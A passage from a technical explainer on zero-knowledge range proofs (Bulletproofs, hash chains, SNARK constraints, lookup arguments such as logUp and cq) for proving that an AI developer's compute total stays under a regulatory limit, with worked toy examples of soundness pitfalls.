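|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 672 bytes | 1 | 1 |
| Bulletproofs+ | 576 bytes | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Bulletproofs++ | 416 bytes | 5 | 3 |
| SwiftRange | 738 bytes | 1.4 | 2 |
| FlashSwift | same as Bulletproofs | 2.3 | 3.2 |

*VeRange* (Zhou and Chau, 2025) reduces the verifier's work further, again with longer proofs. The number of group multiplications its verifier performs grows roughly with the square root of the number of bits. A fleet of 4,096 counters has 262,144 bits, whose square root is 512, so the potential saving is large. Zhou and Chau deployed VeRange on the Ethereum blockchain and report the fastest verification and the lowest gas cost (the fee Ethereum charges for computation) of any range proof based on discrete logarithms. A regulator that runs its own server pays no gas, so running time matters more to it than the fee.

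All three protocols have a transparent setup. For a single proof on d, they would save the regulator a millisecond or two. That hardly justifies adopting new, less familiar software, since the Frozen Heart mistake went unnoticed for years even in the most popular protocol of this kind. The case for switching is stronger when an operator has to produce proofs for thousands of counters.

### Sums of squares

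A prover can also show that d is not negative by committing to four numbers and proving that their squares add up to d. Three squares are enough if the prover uses 4d + 1 instead, because every positive integer of that form is a sum of three squares. If 4d + 1 is not negative, d is at least −1/4, and a whole number that is at least −1/4 is at least zero. For the example's headroom,

4d + 1 = 6,026,137,600,000,001 = 56,000,000² + 53,760,000² + 1².

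The prover doesn't have to split the total into bits, so the number of elements in the proof doesn't depend on the width of the range. One equation can also cover both ends of the range. According to Christ and colleagues, some of these protocols prove that the product of the two differences is not negative, which for a compute total v and a limit B means v(B − v) ≥ 0. Since v and B − v add up to B, they can't both be negative, so both must be zero or more.

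Like the four-square test, this one fails when wraparound is possible. In the toy case, a developer with a total of 12 has d = −2, so 4d + 1 is −7, which equals 94 modulo 101. But 94 is 9² + 3² + 2², so the false claim passes. A large prime doesn't help, because every number modulo a prime is a sum of two squares.

Early protocols avoided the problem by using a group whose order nobody knows, so that a prover cannot exploit wraparound. They usually worked modulo a product of two secret primes, as RSA encryption does. This needs a trusted setup, because anyone who knows the primes can work out the order and forge proofs.

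Couteau, Klooß and colleagues found a way to use ordinary Pedersen commitments in two protocols, CKLR (2021) and Sharp (2022). The prover has to show that the roots are small enough for their squares not to wrap around. Using a range proof for that would be circular, so the protocols use a simpler test. For each root x, the prover commits to a random mask m. The verifier sends a small random number c, and the prover replies with m + cx. The verifier checks that the reply is small and matches the commitments. An honest reply is small because m, c and x all are.

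### When the proved value is a fraction

This test proves something slightly weaker than that the committed value x is a small whole number. Suppose a prover could answer two different challenges, c and c′, with small replies s and s′. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (c − c′)x = s − s′ modulo p, so x equals the fraction (s − s′)/(c − c′) modulo p. The numerator and denominator are both small, but x need not be a small whole number. Klooß (2023), in *On Efficient Zero-Knowledge Arguments*, uses the term *relaxed soundness* for the guarantee that the committed value lies in a range of fractions with short numerators and denominators.

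Fractions exist modulo a prime. For example, one half is 51 modulo 101, because 2 × 51 = 102, which equals 1 modulo 101. A developer who commits to 51 could therefore pass a relaxed proof that the committed value lies between 0 and 15, even though 51 is outside that range.

Whether this matters depends on who makes the commitments. If trusted meters make them, d is an integer of limited size, and a false d equals −k for some small positive k. It could pass only if −k equalled a short fraction N/D in the permitted range modulo p, which would make N + kD a multiple of p. But N + kD is positive and, in groups used in practice, far smaller than p, so a relaxed proof is as good as a standard one. A relaxed proof is also adequate for a single total that the developer chooses itself and never uses again, because the developer could lie more easily by committing to zero.

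It fails when an operator proves separate counters and then adds them. Suppose an operator in the toy case has five machines that each used 4 units, for a true total of 20, twice the limit. The operator adds two invented counters, 51 and 34, which are one half and one third modulo 101. Each passes a relaxed proof as a fraction between 0 and 1. Their sum is 85, which equals −16 modulo 101, the kind of negative entry that the range proofs on the counters were supposed to prevent. The recorded total is then 4, and the headroom of 6 passes.

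In a real group, the operator would need much larger denominators than 2 and 3. But denominators multiply when fractions are added, and an operator with 4,096 counters can choose many denominators. The same objection applies if a developer adds each quarter's total to the next. Christ and colleagues similarly consider Sharp sufficient for anonymous credentials but for only some proofs in confidential transactions.

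Klooß restores standard soundness by adding one element from a group of unknown order, where the prover can't compute a whole number that acts as one half. With an RSA group, the 64-bit proof grows from 360 bytes, for the smallest version of Sharp, to 793, and the scheme now needs a trusted setup. *Class groups*, which also have unknown order, need no trusted setup, but Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that they barely reach the usual security level at 3,392 bits. A single element would then take 424 bytes, and fewer libraries support class groups. With either kind of group, the proof would probably be longer than a Bulletproof.

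Klooß describes the relaxed proofs in Sharp's basic version as more than ten times faster than Bulletproofs. In figures collected by Christ and colleagues, one version of Sharp took 1.17 milliseconds to prove a 64-bit range and 0.75 milliseconds to verify it on a MacBook Pro with a 2.3 GHz Intel i7. In their own tests on an AMD server, Bulletproofs took 11.96 and 2.51 milliseconds. These figures are consistent with a tenfold gain in proving but only about a threefold gain in verification. A Bulletproofs library that used the processor's vector instructions verified in 0.94 milliseconds, which removes most of the difference in verification time.

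Wang and colleagues also object that the challenges must be small, which leaves fewer of them and gives a cheating prover a better chance of guessing one. The protocol has to compensate by repeating the test or using a larger group. For compute declarations, the relaxed proofs suit a trusted-meter fleet, where a single ordinary Bulletproof already takes only milliseconds.

### Hash chains

To commit to a number z with a hash chain, an issuer picks a random string r, applies a hash function H to it z times, and publishes the result, C = H^z(r). The prover can show that z is at least some threshold t by revealing H^(z−t)(r). The verifier hashes this t more times and checks that the result is C. If z were below t, the prover would have to run the hash function backwards, which is infeasible.

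A compute limit is a maximum, so the issuer must commit to the distance from some public ceiling instead. In the toy case, suppose the limit is 10 and the ceiling is 15. For a total of 7, the issuer hashes 15 − 7 = 8 times. The prover must show that the chain has at least 15 − 10 = 5 links, so it reveals the string after three hashes and the verifier adds the other five. With a total of 12, the chain would have only three links, so the proof would be impossible.

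A single chain is too slow for large numbers. The example would need on the order of 10^16 hashes, which would take about 30 years at ten million per second. HashWires, a more recent protocol, uses a separate chain for each digit. In base 16, a 64-bit number needs 16 chains of at most 15 links each.

Comparing digit by digit creates a new problem because 25 is larger than 19 but has a smaller last digit. The issuer can solve this by committing to 19 as well as 25. One of the two commitments then always works, because no threshold from 20 to 25 has a digit larger than the matching digit of 25, and no threshold up to 19 has a digit larger than the matching digit of 19.

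In tests by Christ and colleagues, a base-16 HashWires proof for a 64-bit range was 263 bytes long and took about 2 microseconds to verify, roughly a thousandth of the time for a Bulletproof. HashWires needs no trusted setup, and it probably resists quantum computers because it relies only on hashing. Christ and colleagues consider it the most efficient choice wherever its trust assumption holds.

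The assumption is that the issuer is honest. If the prover makes the hash chain, the chain does not fix one number, because hashing r eight times gives the same result as hashing nine times from any string that hashes to r. The developer could choose that earlier string first and later claim whichever length suited it. A range proof on a Pedersen commitment holds no matter who made the commitment.

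A metering chip could be the issuer, since the verifier must already trust it to count correctly and a few hundred hashes are little work for it. The chip would sign C together with its own identity and the reporting period, then give r to the operator. Christ and colleagues point out that an observer can reuse someone else's hash-chain proof. The signature would make a copied proof useless to a company whose name and chips don't match the signed record.

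This works for one chip, but the verifier can't combine the chips' commitments into a fleet total because hash chains lack the additive property of Pedersen commitments. Adding the outputs of two chains produces a string that isn't the end of any chain the operator knows. The operator could only prove a separate limit for each chip. An equal share of the fleet's limit of 10^16 units is about 2.44×10^12, and each chip in the example used 2.07×10^12, so all of them would pass. But if a few chips did much more computation than the rest, they would fail even with the fleet well under its limit.

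A trusted device could instead collect the 4,096 readings, add them as ordinary numbers and issue one hash-chain commitment to the total. The device could itself also compare the total with the limit, as the guarantee processors in the flexHEG design do. The commitment would still be useful if the law later set a new limit, because the operator could prove that its old total was below the new limit without going back to the hardware.

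## Checking the bits inside a SNARK

A SNARK can include a range check as part of a larger claim. For example, an operator could prove that each accelerator's total is the sum of its hourly readings, that the readings match a log the meter hashed and signed, and that the totals add up to at most the limit B.

Comparing the total with B takes 55 constraints, a tiny part of the work in such a proof. The example fleet produces 5,898,240 hourly readings in 60 days. If each takes eight bytes, eight of them fill one 64-byte block of the hash function SHA-256. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that hashing a block inside a proof takes about 7,500 constraints, so hashing the whole log takes about 5.5 billion. At the million constraints per second they assume for one GPU, proving this would take about an hour and a half.

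### The constraints

The prover supplies the bits of the headroom d as extra hidden inputs, b₀ to b₅₃, and the circuit contains the constraints

b_i(b_i − 1) = 0 for each i,
b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2^53·b₅₃ = B − v.

A Bulletproof checks these same two conditions with inner products. Christ and colleagues find them in every range proof that splits a number into digits, and call them digit validity and representativeness.

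iden3 (2018), the project behind the circuit language Circom, gives an example in its documentation with one line of code for each kind of constraint. The example program also computes the bits, but that computation is not part of what the proof shows. A dishonest prover can run a different program and put any number in place of a bit, so its only restrictions are the constraints.

Checking the 54-bit limit takes 54 bit constraints and one weighted sum. An operator that makes its own commitments also has to check 4,096 counters of 64 bits each, which takes 262,144 bit constraints and 4,096 weighted sums. Adding the counters together adds no constraints in Circom's constraint system, because one constraint can contain a sum of any length, so v₁ + v₂ + … + v₄₀₉₆ can replace v. The total is 266,295 constraints, which take about a quarter of a second on one GPU at the assumed rate.

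### Comparisons that output yes or no

With these constraints, the prover can make a proof only if the total is within the limit. Some rules instead need the circuit to compute whether the total is within the limit and use the result in a later step. For example, a treaty might allow a total above B if the developer holds a permit, and the developer may not want to reveal which condition it meets. The circuit then needs one bit for "within the limit" and another for "has a permit", and requires at least one to be 1.

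The standard way to get the first bit is to add 2^n to d and read the top bit of the result. If d is between 0 and 2^n − 1, the sum is at least 2^n and its top bit is 1. If d is between −2^n and −1, the sum is below 2^n and the top bit is 0. In the toy case, with arithmetic modulo 101, a limit of 10 and n = 4, this gives:

| Total v | d + 16, modulo 101 | In five bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
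| 7 | 19 | 10011 | within the limit |
| 12 | 14 | 01110 | over the limit |
| 60 | 67 | does not fit | no proof possible |
| 96 | 31 | 11111 | wrongly within the limit |

For the 54-bit limit, the comparison takes 55 single-bit constraints and one weighted sum, plus one more constraint if the circuit must enforce that the total is below the limit.

The last row is the wraparound problem again, which circuit programmers have repeatedly missed. Circom's standard library, circomlib, has a comparison called LessThan that takes the width n as a parameter. Trail of Bits' *Circomspect has more passes!* (2023) explains that n limits only the difference between the two inputs, not the inputs themselves. In its example, a user with a balance of zero withdraws p − 1 tokens. Modulo p, that is a withdrawal of −1, which is less than the balance, so the circuit approves it. As with an operator's own counters,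 the fix is to range-check each input separately.

Trail of Bits found that a public catalogue of such bugs, kept by the group 0xPARC, had once recommended LessThan alone to fix an almost identical mistake. In an early version of Dark Forest, a space-conquest game that uses zero-knowledge proofs, this kind of error let players colonise planets far outside the playing field. The developers added a 31-bit range check on the coordinates.

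zkSecurity notes that LessThan also limits the width n to at most 252. Circom's default prime p is a little under 2^254, and with n = 253 the circuit would split a number into 254 bits. Some numbers x would then have two valid sets of bits, those of x and those of x + p, with different top bits, so the prover could choose the result of the comparison.

Another common mistake is to compute a comparison without requiring its result to be true. zkSecurity's *Common Circom Pitfalls and How to Dodge Them, Part 2* describes how the Circom-Pairing library used ten comparisons to check that the parts of a public key were in range, but didn't constrain their outputs, so an out-of-range key still gave a valid proof. The fix was a single constraint requiring the ten outputs to add up to 10. Circom's assert statement also adds no constraint. Asserting that v is at most B makes the operator's software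 stop when v is too large, but a dishonest operator can delete that line and still produce a valid proof.

If the proof only needs to show that the total is within the limit, splitting d into bits directly seems better. It takes slightly fewer constraints and has no comparison output that a developer could forget to constrain.

### Limbs and carries with a small prime

Many current provers work modulo a prime of about 31 bits, because ordinary processors handle such numbers quickly. One popular choice, Baby Bear, is p = 2^31 − 2^27 + 1 = 2,013,265,921. The example's total is about four million times larger than p, so even an honestly reported total wraps around.

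The circuit therefore splits each 64-bit counter into four 16-bit limbs and adds the counters column by column, as in long addition. A limb is at most 65,535, so 4,096 limbs sum to less than 2^12 × 2^16 = 2^28, which is well below p. With 131,072 accelerators, a column could reach almost 2^33 and wrap around several times. A column can safely hold at most 30,720 limbs, so a larger fleet would have to add its counters in groups.

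In each column, the circuit checks that

S + c_in = t + 65,536·c_out,

where S is the sum of the limbs, c_in is the carry from the column before, t is the total's limb and c_out is the carry to the next column. If each accelerator in the example did exactly the same amount of work, its counter would be 2,073,600,000,000 units and the columns would be:

| Column | Limb of each counter | Sum of 4,096 limbs | Carry in | Limb of the total | Carry out |
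|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 52,273 | 214,110,208 | 0 | 4,096 | 3,267 |
| Third | 482 | 1,974,272 | 3,267 | 11,459 | 30 |
| Highest | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The column equation holds only modulo p, so it does not force the carry to be correct. In the second column, the operator could claim a limb of 0 instead of 4,096 and a carry of 1,887,440,068. Multiplying that carry by 65,536 gives 214,110,208 modulo p, as the equation requires.

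A range check on the carry prevents this. A column sum with its incoming carry is at most 2^28 − 1, so an honest prover's carry always fits in 12 bits. If the circuit checks that t has 16 bits and c_out has 12, both sides of the equation are below 2^28. Neither side can wrap around, so they are equal as whole numbers, and only one limb and one carry are possible.

Without this check, the column equations would fix the total only modulo p, because multiplying each one by its place value and adding the results cancels the carries. An operator could then lower its recorded total by any multiple of p, which is 2,013,265,921 units. Since p units is only about 84 minutes of one accelerator's work, the operator could choose almost any total it liked.

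To compare the total with B, the prover supplies four limbs for d, and the circuit checks column by column that v + d = B. These carries are single bits. The final carry has to be zero in both additions, which excludes totals of 2^64 units or more. Altogether, the limbs of v and d and all the carries need fewer than 200 constraints. The counters still need 262,144 bit constraints, now with 16,384 weighted sums instead of 4,096 because there is one for each limb. (Checking each limb against a table, the subject of the next section, avoids most of the bit constraints.)

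### Tying the circuit to an outside commitment

A circuit can prove that some hidden number is below B, but the verifier also needs proof that this is the number the developer committed to. There are several ways to prove this, and most need more constraints than the range check.

The circuit can open a Pedersen commitment by taking v and r as hidden inputs and recomputing vG + rH. In practice, the group elements are elliptic curve points, whose two coordinates are numbers modulo a prime. If the SNARK uses the same prime, adding two points takes about six constraints. The circuit does one addition for each bit of v and of r, so a 64-bit v and a 252-bit r take about 2,100 constraints, including the checks on the bits of r. Working on several bits at a time reduces the number.

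The cryptocurrency Zcash used this kind of arithmetic in its Sapling upgrade. NCC Group (2019) reviewed the code, which included circuits for spending and receiving coins, a hash built like a Pedersen commitment, and the Jubjub curve, whose coordinates are numbers modulo the SNARK's prime.

Commitments on other curves take many more constraints to open. The ristretto255 group, used in the earlier examples, has coordinates modulo 2^255 − 19, so a typical SNARK must emulate each multiplication using limbs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead of limb arithmetic at about 121 times in a different calculation, with large integers modulo Baby Bear. If the same factor applied here, one opening would take about 260,000 constraints.

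A hash commitment avoids elliptic curves. The meter hashes v together with a long random string and publishes the result, and the circuit recomputes the hash. The circuit also subtracts v from B, because a verifier can't do that with a hash. SHA-256 takes about 7,500 constraints per block. Poseidon, a hash function designed for use inside proofs, takes about 75.

| Link computed in the circuit | Constraints for one value | Constraints for 4,096 separate values |
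|---|---|---|
| Pedersen, matching curve | 2,100 | 8.8 million |
| Pedersen, other curve (rough guess) | 260,000 | 1.1 billion |
| SHA-256 | 7,500 | 31 million |
| Poseidon | 75 | 310,000 |

If trusted meters make Pedersen commitments, the circuit only has to open their sum. With hashes, it has to open each one.

Poseidon is slow to compute outside a proof, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use it for the developer's records but choose SHA-256 for their network taps, which would have to hash hundreds of gigabytes per second. Poseidon would be fast enough for a meter that commits to one number an hour. The argument for using SHA-256 in a meter is that security chips commonly have tested circuitry for it already.

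A *commit-and-prove* link needs no constraints. Some SNARKs already include a Pedersen commitment to the hidden input, C′ = vG + r′H. If the outside commitment is C = vG + rH in the same group, then C − C′ = (r − r′)H. The prover uses a sigma protocol to show that it knows r − r′. This adds one group element and one number to the proof, or 64 bytes. If the two committed values were different, C − C′ would also contain a multiple of G, and the prover could pass only by finding the secret relation between G and H.

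Using the meters' Pedersen commitments directly as inputs to the SNARK takes by far the least work, but the SNARK has to use the same group as the commitments. Most provers that work with a 31-bit prime commit to their data with hashes, so they can't use this method. Bulletproofs can prove general circuits as well as ranges, and it takes Pedersen commitments directly as inputs, but its verifier's work grows with the size of the circuit.

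If a fleet's meters already publish Pedersen commitments, a SNARK that proves only the threshold would be unnecessary, since a 672-byte Bulletproof proves the same thing. A SNARK is worth using if the proof must also cover logs or signatures. In that case, it would help to choose the commitment scheme before anyone builds the meters.

### A running counter for a training run

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which needs no new chips, puts a compute limit inside a much larger proof about training. Before the run, the developer publishes one hash covering a private description of a training step, the initial weights, the dataset and a list of claims. One of the claims is a maximum number of FLOP, F_max. The proof for step t then includes

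F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step,  F(t) ≤ F_max.

The circuit calculates F_step from the private description, which gives the size of every matrix multiplication in the step. It does not use a hardware counter. The rest of the proof has to show that the chips carried out the step as described.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the addition and the comparison take fewer than 100 constraints per step. That is about right for bit checks, since the headroom under a limit of 10^25 FLOP takes up to 84 bits to write if the counter counts single operations. By comparison, proving a full training step for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would take about 26 trillion constraints.

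The developer would prove the layers separately and in parallel, then combine the proofs by *recursion*, in which a further proof shows that they are all valid. The final proof would be about 200 kilobytes, however large the computation.

All these figures are estimates. Nearly all the work is in checking individual multiplications and additions, which the paper estimates at 90 constraints each, with a possible range of 50 to 150. The assumed proving speed may also be optimistic. More fundamentally, nobody has yet proved the backward pass of training, which computes how to adjust the weights, for a full language model in the number format that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their open problems, because a negative result would require redesigning the protocol.

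Proving every step is also far too expensive. Proving one full step would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving a run of 100,000 steps would therefore cost $1.4 billion, compared with a training budget that the paper sets at $100 million. The auditor would instead choose steps at random after the developer's records were frozen. With 1,000 random steps, cheating in 1% of all steps would escape detection about once in 23,000 attempts, but a single bad step would escape 99% of the time.

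The developer could falsify a running counter with one bad step by resetting it to zero. In the design as described, the counter is public, so anyone would see it fall.

### Hiding the counter

A public counter reveals the exact total and the FLOP per step. A rival who could guess how much text the model processes in each step could estimate the model's size from the FLOP per step, although the design otherwise keeps the architecture private.

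Instead, the developer could publish a Poseidon hash of F(t) and a fresh random string. Each step's proof would open the previous hash, add F_step, check the headroom and produce the next hash. The two hashes take about 150 constraints, and the hidden counter needs its own range check, so a step would need perhaps 400 constraints in all.

Hiding the counter also hides a reset, so sampling would no longer be enough for this part of the proof. The update depends only on the description of the step, not on the weights or data, so the developer could prove the counter separately for all 100,000 steps. This would need about 40 million constraints, which would take about 40 seconds on one GPU at the assumed speed. If every step is identical, the developer could instead prove one multiplication, F_step times the number of steps. Random sampling would still test whether the chips performed the described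 steps.

Even with the counter hidden, an auditor could probably make a fair estimate of the total, because the number of steps is public in this design and the auditor's taps record how much data passes between machines, which depends on the model's size. Hiding the counter would mainly protect the exact figure and keep it from the public.

### Under-declared compute

A developer trying to appear below a threshold could train a larger model, use more data or run more steps than it declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that each of these is easier to detect than cheating in general.

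If the model is wider than declared, the hash tree of its initial weights has the wrong shape, and opening a single weight reveals the mismatch. If it has extra layers, the recorded chain of layers ends too early and the gradients don't match the declared model. The taps would also show too much traffic. If there are extra training steps, the number of exchanges the taps recorded doesn't match the number of steps the developer declared.

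Detecting extra data takes a few more checks. The committed dataset and a committed random seed determine which examples belong in each step. If a developer trains on α times the declared data, a fraction 1 − 1/α of the steps use examples outside the dataset. The chance that Q random checks all miss these steps is α^(−Q). Seven checks detect a doubling of the data with 99% probability, while a 10% increase takes 49. The fleet that used 1.27×10^25 FLOP over 90 days would have to understate its data by a factor of about 1.27 to get under the limit, and 20 checks would detect this with 99% probability.

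The paper estimates that checking only for under-declared compute would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 full-step challenges. It warns that a formal analysis, which nobody has done yet, might reveal exceptions.

These checks apply only to one declared run on machines with taps. The taps don't capture traffic between GPUs in the same machine, and a run in another building would not appear in the records. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning after pre-training or runs spread over several data centres. Since the EU's total includes more than pre-training, a provider could prove that its pre-training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP and still be over the threshold.

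## Checking limbs against a lookup table

A SNARK can check a number in pieces larger than a bit, called limbs. A 64-bit counter can be split into four 16-bit limbs, and a limb is valid if it appears in a public table of the numbers from 0 to 65,535. A *lookup argument* proves that every hidden limb appears in the table without revealing which row it matches. Four lookups replace the 64 constraints that check individual bits, but the circuit still needs a weighted sum to show that the limbs make up the right counter.

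Setty, Thaler and Wahby's *Unlocking the lookup singularity with Lasso* describes the extreme case, a table of every number below 2^128. It would check a 128-bit number in one lookup instead of at least 129 constraints, but the table is too large to write down. In most lookup arguments, the prover's work grows with the number of table rows as well as the number of lookups, so wider limbs are not always better.

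### Sorting the values into the table

In *plookup* (Gabizon and Williamson, 2020), the prover merges the looked-up values with the table and sorts the result. For the values 3, 1, 3 and the table 0 to 3, the merged list is 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3. The proof shows that the neighbouring pairs in this list are those in the table, (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), plus a pair of equal numbers for each looked-up value, (1, 1), (3, 3) and (3, 3).

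If one of the 3s were a 5, the list would need the pair (5, 5). But a list that starts at 0 can only reach 5 through a pair like (3, 5), which is neither a step in the table nor a pair of equal numbers. Course notes from ZKDL Camp describe the test in terms of gaps. The table 1, 4, 8 has gaps of 3 and 4, and inserting a false value of 5 produces gaps of 3, 1 and 3.

Gabizon and Williamson give batches of range checks as a common use of lookups. The drawback is that the prover has to commit to the entire sorted list, which is as long as the values and the table combined.

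### Sums of fractions

Haböck (2022), in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*, replaces the sorted list with a count for each row. Let f₁, …, f_n be the looked-up values and t₁, …, t_N the rows of the table, and let m_j be the number of times t_j occurs among the values. The method, usually called logUp, uses the identity

1/(X + f₁) + … + 1/(X + f_n) = m₁/(X + t₁) + … + m_N/(X + t_N).

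For the values 3, 1, 3 and the table 0 to 3, the counts are 0, 1, 0 and 2, and the identity is

1/(X+3) + 1/(X+1) + 1/(X+3) = 0/X + 1/(X+1) + 0/(X+2) + 2/(X+3).

If the first value is 5 instead, the left side contains 1/(X+5), which is undefined at X = −5. Every term on the right is defined there for any counts, so the two sides can't be the same function. Haböck proves that, in general, a sum of such fractions can be written in only one way.

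The fractions come from a product. The values 3, 1, 3 give (X+3)(X+1)(X+3) = (X+1)(X+3)², and a circuit needs many constraints to check a power whose exponent is hidden. Taking the derivative of the logarithm turns each factor into a fraction and each exponent into a multiplier. (Bulletproofs++ applies the same identity to its base-16 digits.)

The verifier tests the identity at a single random X, which it picks after the prover has committed to the values and the counts. In the toy case, with arithmetic modulo 101, suppose X is 10. Then 1/11 is 46 and 1/13 is 70, so both sides of the honest identity equal 70 + 46 + 70 = 186, which is 85 modulo 101. If 5 replaces the first 3, the left side becomes 27 + 46 + 70 = 143, which is 42 modulo 101. A prover who knew in advance that X would be 10 could match this by claiming that 3 occurs 49 times, since 46 + 49 × 70 is also 42 modulo 101. With those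 values and counts, the identity holds only at X = 10.

Multiplying out the denominators leaves a polynomial of degree at most n + N − 1, so a false list passes for at most n + N − 1 choices of X, which is why one random number is enough. With 16,384 lookups and 65,536 rows, at most 81,919 choices are bad. The chance of picking one is negligible for a 252-bit prime, but for the 31-bit Baby Bear prime it is about one in 25,000, which is too high. Provers that use small primes therefore draw X from an *extension field*, a larger number system built on the same prime. If the extension field has p⁴ elements, where p is the Baby Bear prime, the chance falls to about 5×10^−33.

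### The condition on the characteristic

The *characteristic* of a field is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0. The field of integers modulo p has characteristic p, and so do its extension fields. Haböck requires the characteristic to be larger than the number of looked-up values.

In the toy case, for example, an operator who lists the false value 5 exactly 101 times adds 101/(X+5) to the left side. Since 101 is zero modulo 101, this term is zero and the verifier accepts the proof.

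The example fleet has at most 32,768 limbs, far below Baby Bear's p of about two billion. A proof covering hourly readings would get closer to this limit. A reading of 1.44×10^9 units fits in two 16-bit limbs, so each accelerator needs 2,880 lookups over 60 days, and one lookup argument could cover just under 700,000 accelerators. A larger fleet would have to split its readings between several arguments. Eagen and Haböck (2024) also describe a way around the condition that extends the method to binary fields, where 1 + 1 is 0 and a false value would otherwise only need to appear twice to pass the check.

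### Putting the identity into a circuit

Circuits multiply but don't divide, so the prover supplies each fraction as another hidden number. For each value, the prover supplies h_i and the circuit checks that h_i(X + f_i) = 1. For each row, the prover supplies g_j and the circuit checks that g_j(X + t_j) = m_j. The circuit then checks that the h's and the g's have the same sum. This takes one constraint per lookup and one per row. The documentation for the *logderivlookup* package (pkg.go.dev, 2023) likewise describes the number of constraints as linear in both.

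The verifier must choose X after the prover has committed to the limbs, and not every SNARK has a step for this. Hafezi, Anthoine and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK: Lookup Table Arguments* that Groth16, a SNARK often used with Circom, has to be replaced by a variant that commits to part of its hidden input. The usual definition of a lookup covers all the hidden numbers in the circuit, but the limbs are only some of them. One remedy is to copy the list of hidden numbers and set every position that doesn't hold a limb to a number that is certainly in the table, such as 0.

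### The short top limb

The headroom under the example's limit takes 54 bits. Three 16-bit limbs cover 48 of them and leave a top limb, a, of 6 bits. An ordinary lookup would accept any a up to 65,535, so it would show only that the headroom fits in 64 bits.

The circuit can fix this with a second lookup that checks whether 1,024a is in the same table. If a is at most 63, then 1,024a is at most 64,512 and passes. If a is between 64 and 65,535, then 1,024a is at least 65,536 and fails.

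The top limb needs both the ordinary lookup and the shifted one. For example, if the table holds 0 to 3 and the top limb a should be a single bit, the shifted value is 2a. Modulo 101, a = 51 gives 2a = 102, which reduces to 1, so the shifted lookup accepts it. Only the ordinary lookup rejects it, because 51 is not in the table.

The alternative is a separate table with 64 rows. For one number, the shifted lookup is better because it adds one constraint instead of 64. For 4,096 counters of 54 bits each, shifted lookups would add 4,096 constraints, while the small table would still add 64. A developer can often avoid the problem by proving that the headroom fits in 64 bits. This works just as well if the circuit rules out wraparound and checks the carries between limbs.

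### What the example fleet needs

The table gives the number of constraints for three jobs: a single total, the fleet's 4,096 counters, and all of the fleet's hourly readings. It leaves out the weighted sums.

| Method | One 64-bit total | 4,096 counters of 64 bits | 5,898,240 readings of 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit constraints | 64 | 262,144 | 189 million |
| 8-bit limbs, 256-row table | 264 | 33,024 | 23.6 million |
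| 16-bit limbs, 65,536-row table | 65,540 | 81,920 | 11.9 million |

For a single total, the large table takes about a thousand times as many constraints as checking bits, because it has 65,536 rows and only four lookups use them. Even the 256-row table adds more constraints than it saves. A 16-row table would need 16 lookups and 16 rows, or 32 constraints. This is half as many as checking bits, which already takes very few.

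The 4,096 counters need 16,384 lookups with 16-bit limbs and 32,768 with 8-bit limbs. The smaller table still wins easily. It beats bit constraints from five counters upwards, and the larger table overtakes it only above 16,320 counters. The best width for this fleet is actually 11 bits, with six limbs per counter, 2,048 rows and 26,624 constraints in all. (Six such limbs hold 66 bits, and the two extra bits do no harm with a large prime.)

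At the million constraints per second assumed in the previous section, lookups would cut the time for the counters' range checks from a quarter of a second to about 0.03 seconds. That saving is too small to justify redesigning a compute report.

The meter readings are a better reason to use a lookup table, especially if the meters hash with Poseidon instead of SHA-256. Hashing the whole log with SHA-256 takes about 5.5 billion constraints, so 189 million for bit checks on the readings would add only 3%. Poseidon needs about a hundredth as many constraints, so hashing would take some 55 million and the bit checks would become the largest part of the proof. Using 16-bit lookups would reduce the 189 million to 12 million.

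### Leaving out the fractions

Besides satisfying the constraints, the prover in most SNARKs must commit to every hidden number, and logUp adds many of them. With 8-bit limbs, the fleet's proof needs 33,024 fractions and 256 counts on top of the limbs. Haböck replaces each group of roughly ten fractions with a single committed sum, so the prover commits to fewer numbers but the equations are more complicated.

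Papini and Haböck (2023), in *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR*, remove the committed fractions altogether, so the fleet's prover commits to only the 256 counts in addition to the limbs. The prover adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. It never divides, because

a/b + c/d = (ad + cb)/(bd),

and it can carry the numerator and the denominator as separate numbers. The fractions for the table go in with a minus sign, so the total should be zero.

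In the toy case at X = 10, the sum has three fractions for the values, four for the table and one zero as padding. Two rounds of adding in pairs reduce these eight terms to two, 4,550/18,590 and −420/1,716. The numerator of their sum is 4,550 × 1,716 − 420 × 18,590 = 0. The verifier accepts if the final numerator is zero and the final denominator is nonzero.

The verifier checks the tree with the Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum (GKR) protocol. Starting from the top, the protocol reduces a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer below at a random point. At the bottom, the verifier only has to check the committed limbs and counts at one random point, so the prover doesn't commit to the layers in between.

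This takes about 43 multiplications per looked-up value, compared with 19 for the simplest form of logUp. But committing to a number on an elliptic curve takes as long as several hundred multiplications. Papini and Haböck therefore forecast at least a tenfold saving with elliptic-curve commitments and a two- to tenfold saving with hash-based ones. They based these figures on operation counts, not measurements.

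The proof gets longer because the prover sends several numbers for each step of each layer. For the fleet's 8-bit limbs, the tree has 16 layers and the messages contain roughly 540 numbers, or 17 kilobytes at 32 bytes each.

### cq and cached quotients

*cq* (Eagen, Fiore and Gabizon, 2022) starts from the same identity, but after the table is preprocessed, the prover's work does not depend on the table's size. It uses a *polynomial commitment*, in which the prover encodes a list as the values of a polynomial at fixed points, commits to the polynomial, and can later prove its value at any point the verifier chooses.

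Let T(X) be the polynomial whose values at N fixed points are the rows of the table, and let m(X) do the same for the counts. With a random challenge β, the prover forms a third polynomial, A(X), whose value at the j-th point is m_j/(t_j + β). These are the fractions on the table side of logUp. To show that A is correct, the prover uses the equation given in *Lookup arguments*, a set of online notes:

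A(X)(T(X) + β) − m(X) = Q(X)Z(X).

Z(X) is zero at all N points. If some quotient Q satisfies the equation, the left side is also zero at those points, so every fraction is correct.

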